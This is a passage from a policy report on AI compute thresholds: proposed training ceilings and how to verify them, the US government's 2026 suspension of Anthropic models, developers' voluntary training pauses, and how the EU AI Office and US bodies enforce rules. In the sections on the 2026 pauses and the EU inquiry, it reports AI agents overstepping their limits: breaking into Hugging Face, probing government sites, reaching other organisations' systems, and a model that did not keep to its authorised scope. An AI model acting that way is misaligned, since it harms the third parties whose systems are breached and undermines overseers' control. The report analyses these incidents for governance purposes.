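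| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | None given | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The figure for Al Ramiah and co-authors is the least certain. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a number that regulatory proposals often cite, and describe it as an "initial ceiling" that triggers more scrutiny when a developer crosses it. *How to Catch a GPU*, which shares an author with their paper, lists the number as a ban.

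MIRI's ceiling is about three times the compute of GPT-3 and a twentieth of the 2 x 10^25 FLOP usually given for GPT-4, so it would prohibit new models on the scale of those already in use. The ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is about 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At Clark's prices, a training run at MIRI's ceiling costs about $1 million and one at 10^27 FLOP about $1 billion.

Part of this thousandfold gap comes from differences in what the thresholds are meant to prevent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), whose author works at MIRI, explains the reasoning behind a regime like MIRI's. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop models that could cause a catastrophe directly, and also weaker models that could speed up AI research or be modified into something worse. Covering the weaker models requires a much lower threshold. MIRI's separate limit on post-training serves the same purpose,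 because developers could otherwise keep improving the strong models that already exist. xAI reportedly used 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4's post-training, a thousand times that limit.

The choice of limit also depends on how quickly training is expected to become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^24 in a little over six years. If it falls 60-fold a year, that would take less than two years. An author who expects fast progress and wants a lasting limit will therefore choose a lower number. Al Ramiah and co-authors would instead let an expert panel revise the ceiling, using broad capability tests to detect when newer models reach old scores with less compute.

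The proposals also differ less than their bans suggest. The two with a ban at 10^27 FLOP would let a licensing authority refuse any run of 10^25 or more. Miotti's limit on speed is tighter still. A cluster at that limit, 10^19 operations per second, working at 40 percent of its rated speed, would reach 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP in one year and 10^27 in about eight. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, so a cluster at that limit would reach 10^27 in under ten months.

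### What verification would require

A ceiling needs a registry of chips, regular reports from data centres, and inspectors who can check both. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that new chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that the factories need. Nuclear suppliers are more dispersed, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each good under nuclear export controls, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

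Chips that companies already own are harder to trace. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably match many of the others, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that this would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If one owner had them all, and each was as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^27 operations in about a month. They probably belong to many different owners, but a treaty partner would want proof of that.

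Data centres would then have to report how customers use their chips. Inspectors could compare the reports with camera footage and measurements of power and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If they still had doubts, the operator could switch the chips off while the inspectors watched.

A low ceiling is harder to enforce than a high one because small facilities are much harder to find than large ones, and developers might disperse training over smaller clusters. MIRI's proposal sets a low ceiling of 10^24 FLOP despite this difficulty. Sixteen H100s at Meta's working speed would need about five years to reach it, so even a cluster just under the size limit is a small risk. But the same sixteen chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and a run of that size costs only about $10,000 at Clark's prices, so the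 monitors would have to deal with a great many universities and small firms.

The political requirement is probably harder to meet than the technical one. Barnett thinks the United States and China could negotiate an agreement and bring in their allies. He cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites, but concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept comparable inspections of AI today, especially at military data centres. Inspectors would also see commercial work in progress, which was hardly a concern at missile bases. Someone would also have to respond if a state cheated. Barnett mentions diplomatic and economic pressure and, in extreme cases, military force, while *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover the response.

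### What a ceiling would cost

The main drawback of a ceiling is that, while it lasts, people go without whatever better models would have done, in medicine or science for example. Barnett would limit this loss by letting people keep using existing models, which he considers safe enough, and by permitting some training for narrow and safe purposes. Even with these exceptions, most of the future benefits would be lost. Investors have also built data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

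Barnett believes that a ceiling meant to last more than a few months would also require restrictions on research, because better methods would otherwise make dangerous models possible below it. Governments would have to decide which research increases general capability, and perhaps interview researchers regularly about their work. That would be far more intrusive than counting operations, and it may be the strongest objection to the whole approach.

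Barnett replies that waiting could be worse, because governments can't easily undo the training of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove to another country that every copy is gone. This is a good argument for preventing training instead of use. Whether it justifies a ceiling today depends on how likely catastrophe is, and Barnett asks only for preparation: tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing ways to monitor what chips do.

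Even this much may be hard to get from the current US administration. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a hearing in July 2026 that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global (2026) reported. A month earlier, the department had restricted two AI models without issuing any new regulation.

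### What held models back in 2026

#### The order against Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

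The government's concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. That testing had not legally delayed the release, and it did not stop the government from ordering access suspended afterwards.

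Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, neither of which refers to training compute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

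Both were legally questionable. The department had long advised companies that remote access to software is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that such private letters are common for shipments of chip technology to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

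Accounts differ on who made the decision. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such a letter needed no review by other departments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing for influence, with the government's testing centre playing only a minor role.

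The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls this an ad hoc regulatory regime. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

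OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 at the time, and the government asked it to limit the model to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, though no order required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". The Anthropic letter had added some pressure to comply. A June executive order invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict models if they don't take part.

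The US government can therefore take a model away from the public in a day, without a law on AI. Its order restricted who could use Anthropic's models but did not stop the company from training new ones. If the order had lasted, though, shutting out foreign employees would have hampered the company's research.

#### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI's pauses did stop training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, which define levels by what a model can do. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model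 citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of Astra's delay.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote that meeting the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

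Smaller runs resumed earlier, under tighter controls. OpenAI's decision resembled a compute ceiling in that the largest run could not proceed until smaller ones had provided evidence that it was safe. But OpenAI set the conditions itself and decided when it had met them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported a similar pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. In September, the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI had stopped training again. Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

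| What stopped | Who decided | Basis | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export-control law | 12 to 30 June; approved organisations could use Mythos from 26 June |
| Full launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Voluntary | A temporary limit from late June |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | OpenAI | Security incident and its own framework | Two weeks |
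| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI | Security incident and its own framework | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Anthropic | Its own decision | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | OpenAI | Its own decision after further incidents | From September, until it was confident of its safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Internal tests | Planned October release shelved |

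These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept a costly delay without a legal order. Law may still be necessary, because companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to stop training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

### Were the disclosure laws too new to judge?

Supporters of the disclosure laws can fairly object that 2026 was too early to test them. California's law had been in effect for five months when Lutnick sent his letter. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, five days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The laws in New York and Illinois start in 2027.

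California's law may have had an unseen influence on OpenAI's pauses. Continuing with Astra in breach of the company's Preparedness Framework could have been illegal if that is the framework the law requires it to follow, and the law would have applied to OpenAI only because it had crossed a compute threshold. But OpenAI attributed the pauses to the incident and the model's capabilities, and any fine would have been small, so the law was at best a minor reason for them.

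These laws can grow stronger as regulators bring their first cases, auditors in Illinois start work, and courts and insurers get several years of reports to compare. But California's agencies will still lack the power to block a dangerous model, because the statute doesn't grant it. Disclosure may also come too late, since the public transparency report is due at release and the problems at OpenAI arose earlier, during training and internal tests.

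The European act has more potential to restrain developers, because the Commission could treat the release of a plainly dangerous model as a breach of the duty to mitigate systemic risks. If a company held back a model to avoid a fine for such a breach, that would be good evidence that a threshold can restrain a developer.

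## Can the EU AI Office enforce its threshold?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and have a dangerous model taken off the market. Its AI Office supervises the developers. By early December the Office had sent two rounds of formal questions, but no fine, recall or finding of a breach had become public. The Office depends on developers to report how much compute they used, although it has other ways to identify the most capable models.

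### Estimating the compute

If Meta were planning Llama 3.1 405B today, the European Commission would expect it to estimate the model's total training compute before starting the main pre-training run. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. They don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

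Meta could use any method that it believed accurate to within 30 percent. It could count operations from the model's design, using the formula that gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Or it could start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips x seconds of use x peak speed x utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Developers often report their chip use in GPU-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. In one of the guidelines' examples, a small language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission used a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumed 50 percent utilisation. That comes to about 6.6 x 10^23 FLOP, although the guidelines give 6.5 x 10^23.

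Meta's cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, working at about 41 percent of rated speed, could perform 5.7 x 10^23 operations a day and cross the European threshold in less than 18 days. To reach Meta's total, it would need about 26 million GPU-hours:

26 million GPU-hours x 3,600 seconds x 989 trillion x 0.41 = 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

The two methods agree here only because the 26 million GPU-hours was calculated from the total. Using GPU-hours from the cluster's logs would make the calculation an independent check. If the logs showed 40 million GPU-hours, for example, the result would be 5.8 x 10^25 FLOP, and the Office could ask Meta to explain the difference.

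The compute estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If Meta had assumed 50 percent, as the Commission did in its example, the same 26 million GPU-hours would have given 4.6 x 10^25 FLOP, which is about 22 percent too high but within the permitted margin. An error of that size doesn't affect whether a model this large crosses the threshold, but it could for a smaller model. If a developer estimates 8 x 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 1.04 x 10^25, the estimate is still acceptable, though the developer must notify the Commission if it finds out.

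The developer also has to decide which operations to count. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it builds a model by merging the weights of existing models, it also counts the compute that went into them.

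A developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, reward models and the training of a teacher model used for distillation when it counts training compute. Some of these exclusions require the developer's judgement. For example, it decides whether research produced training data for the model, which counts, or only taught its staff something, which doesn't.

### Notifying the Commission, and objecting

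With an estimate of 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, Meta would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the compute to two significant figures and explaining how it arrived at that number.

If the estimate had been below 10^25, Meta would still have had to keep tracking its compute after release. The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model. A model released at 8 x 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through more reinforcement learning.

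Meta could object to the classification in its notification. Its most promising argument would be that the model won't match the most advanced ones, which it would have to support with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission also strongly advises companies to include details of the model's design and data. When it decides, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, which would count against a model at almost four times the threshold. It has already ruled out the argument that a company's safeguards make its model safe enough to exempt, since the act requires safeguards for such models anyway.

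An objection doesn't suspend the duties, so Meta would have to evaluate and secure the model while it waited for an answer. Before rejecting the objection, the Commission would have to send Meta a draft of its decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepted the objection, the additional duties would end, but Meta would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially. The Commission could still designate the model later because of its capabilities.

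If a company fails to notify the Commission of a model when it should, the Commission can fine the company and classify the model anyway, but it first has to find out about the failure.

### Who checks the figure?

Since developers report their own compute, the Office needs other evidence to test their figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates several possible sources, and all of them have gaps:

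- Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and how much power they draw. These records would fit easily into the hardware formula, but they don't add up a customer's use across several cloud companies, and they are no help with Meta's own data centres.
- Power consumption gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does. It can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published an error rate for the method.
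- Software can recognise AI training from its pattern of power and network use. It has been right 95 percent of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the work.
- H100 chips already have counters that track operations. Nvidia designed them for debugging, so a determined developer could probably tamper with them. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about another four years to become widespread.

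The Office would therefore have to rely mostly on the developer's own records, which it can now demand. An employee who knew that a figure was false could report it through the Office's new whistleblower channel. Independent estimates from Epoch AI can also help, but they are typically off by a factor of about two, so they could raise suspicion about an unreported model at 5 x 10^25 FLOP but not about one at 1.1 x 10^25.

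This weakness matters most for models near the threshold. Meta could have understated the compute of Llama 3.1 405B by a factor of three, and the model would still have been covered. If a model's reported compute is below the threshold but its performance attracts attention, the Commission can designate it without settling the compute figure. Poor verification is a much bigger problem for a ceiling on compute, because a developer just below the ceiling faces no further scrutiny and has a lot to gain from a false count.

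### What the Office can do

The powers are meant to escalate, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from a developer | Requests in August and November |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code | None |
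| Request measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine a developer (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Before testing a model or requesting measures, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer then promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar procedure. This kind of procedure can produce results without years of litigation, although a vague promise would achieve little.

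The Commission imposes these fines itself. Christoph expects this to avoid a problem with the EU's data protection law, which relies on national authorities in 27 countries, some of them understaffed.

#### The first requests

In its first two years, the Office worked mainly through conversation. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office still calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, and turns to formal powers when these don't settle its concerns.

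The AI Office used a formal power for the first time on 24 August 2026, when it requested information from developers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

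The Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published a summary of their training data. Mätzler writes that the Office expected companies to have checked by then whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, but none of the public accounts mentions a challenge to a compute figure.

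These requests may have been less binding than the reports suggest. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and companies do have a duty to cooperate. But the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request gets another one before it risks a fine for not answering. Giving a false or misleading answer is riskier than not answering.

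#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office then turned to the summer's security incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that after the attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed an inquiry into both companies. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether it applies to these incidents. A Commission official conceded that the Office wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU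 market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this broad interpretation could lead to the first court cases.

The dispute affects how useful the threshold is as an early warning. Through the notification, the Office may know of a very large model months before its release. But if the lawyers are right, the Office can't use its powers over what the model does before then, even if the model attacks another company.

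On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, better reporting rules would solve only part of the problem.

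On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. This was almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face. In June, the US government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline within a day, on a much weaker legal basis.

A slow start doesn't show that the Office will be weak. The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, also started slowly. The largest platforms' duties took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

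### Who works there

The Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reports more than 100 staff a year after the launch, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports more than 125 in the autumn of 2025.

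According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Office had more than 140 staff by June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that at the start of August the two units that enforce the act, one for compliance and one for safety, had 71 people in total. Many of the Office's other staff don't work on supervision, because the Office also promotes AI research, innovation and uses such as health care.

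The Commission expects to hire about 40 more people for these two units during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) says this depends on the EU's next budgets and that the Commission may postpone or stop the hiring. The call includes specialists in AI chips and training infrastructure, who could check a developer's compute estimate, and experts in testing models and protecting their weights.

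The AI Office finds it hard to recruit technical staff. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard selection test, and the initial contract lasts only a year, though it can be extended to up to six. Transformer found that recent salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed, while AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year. Hiring also takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Officials also feel political pressure to recruit from all 27 member states.

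The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it has no AI law to enforce. In August 2025, it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than usual civil service salaries and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

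Two of the Office's most important jobs, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were still vacant that autumn. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, to the post.

### Too small, or small enough?

The think tank Pour Demain concluded that the Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. According to Christoph, it recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If all 40 new recruits arrive and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027, and not all of them will work on general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had already argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 people.

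The Office's work is also growing. Recent changes to EU law put it in charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms. The number of models above the threshold is rising too. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33, which would mean about two enforcement staff per model. If the Centre for the Governance of AI's forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 is right, a staff of 111 would have between one and almost three models per person.

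But the Office deals with companies, and few of them work at the frontier (Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate five to ten in the United States). A company can reuse much of its testing method and security across several models, so a team that knows the company well doesn't have to start again with each release. With seventy-one people, the Office could assign about six to each of a dozen developers.

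The Office has also recruited specialists. Early members of the safety unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's institute. The unit can call on the act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

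Outside experts can't entirely replace permanent staff. Christoph thinks there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to test frontier models than officials to supervise them, and the Commission's guidelines acknowledge that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would make it less dependent on companies' own test results, but it would still need people to run the tests.

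The AI Office probably has enough staff now to enforce the threshold itself. A notification contains one number and an explanation of how the developer calculated it, and a few specialists could examine dozens of these a year. Judging whether a company has found and reduced the dangers of its model takes far more people. It also has to happen quickly, because a developer can release several new versions in the time the Commission takes to hire one tester.

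## Who would enforce thresholds in the United States?

No American agency has the EU AI Office's combination of powers and staff. The people best able to test frontier models work at a small federal centre that can't order developers to do anything. State officials can punish developers under the laws with compute thresholds, but they have much less experience with AI. The federal government planned to collect compute figures itself under Executive Order 14110, but the plan ended when the order was revoked.

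### The reporting rule that lapsed

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers. In September 2024 the department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule to do this, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. A company would have had to report every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to start within six months. Owners of the largest computing clusters would have had to report too. The bureau could have sent follow-up questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. It expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds at first.

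The bureau was a reasonable choice. It licenses exports of advanced chips, so its staff knew the hardware. It also needed no new act of Congress, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the government survey industries that matter for national defence.

But the proposed rule carried out an executive order, which the next president could revoke on his own. Trump revoked it on his first day, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal went no further.

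The rule would have given a federal office companies' compute figures early, and the right to ask how a company had arrived at them. California's law doesn't require developers to give their compute figures to anyone. The federal rule would not have solved the problem of verification, though, because companies would have reported their own figures.

### A testing centre without powers

The federal testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and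 Innovation* (2025). In the autumn of 2026, after Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks as evaluating American and foreign models, writing guidelines, helping industry draft voluntary standards, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. None of these tasks lets the centre demand a document or delay a release.

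The centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer consents. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such tests in 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic had already done so under Biden. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, contrasts this with the government's car-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. An AI tester can't buy an unreleased model the way that agency can buy a car from a dealer.

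Few people doubt the centre's expertise. Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese company's model with American ones, and the centre completed the comparison within about three weeks of the model's release on 16 June 2026. It judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. An assessment like this needs no compute figure, so it is useful for finding dangerous models below a threshold.

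#### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At Clark's prices, $10 million would pay for training one model at the European threshold, or cover about a tenth of the cost of one at the Californian threshold. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it can spend about $15 million this year.

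The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. The institute is arguing for a bigger budget, but Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave a similar figure at a hearing in July, saying the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". At the same hearing Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that it could use more money. He said the government struggles to recruit evaluators because they can easily earn more at private companies.

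Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer reports that a House rule also kept the bill from authorising more than $20 million. He withdrew another amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and that cap may matter as much as the budget.

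The Great American AI Act, a broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The draft also contains a clause that would preempt many state AI laws. Most Democrats found the clause too broad, which all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress.

#### Directors removed, reports halted

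The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a story by a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Hindustan Times, says some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

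The administration has also restricted what the centre publishes. In May, according to the same *Journal* reporter, White House officials had it take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

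The centre did not stop publishing entirely, although the Associated Press writes that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the instruction. In October the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on AI agents that escape control. The first document assesses a Chinese model and the second gives general advice, so the public cannot learn from either how dangerous a new American model is.

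### The June order gives the decision to the NSA

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up federal testing without a compute threshold. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the Treasury, the Department of War, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA then decides which models qualify. The agencies consult several bodies about the benchmark, including NIST, the centre's parent.

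Developers of covered models may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that this is voluntary. The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been submitting models for voluntary tests for a few years. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing.

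The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it can miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a capability benchmark can identify. But developers cannot plan around a secret benchmark as they can around a compute figure. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it might miss a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The centre's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but only in unclassified evaluations.

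The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for AI models. A duty to report compute is none of these, so a later administration could propose a rule like the lapsed one without contradicting that clause.

### Who enforces the state laws

Under California's SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which is best known for handling earthquakes and wildfires but also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for the law's civil penalties. Employees can sue a company that punishes them for reporting a danger, but members of the public can't sue under the law. SB 53 didn't give the emergency office or the attorney general's office a technical unit for examining models.

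New York's amended RAISE Act creates an enforcement office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and share its running costs, which makes it less dependent on the state budget. The attorney general can sue for penalties. The department has regulated banks' cybersecurity since 2017, so it has experience examining companies' technical systems, but the office still has to recruit specialists whom developers could pay far more.

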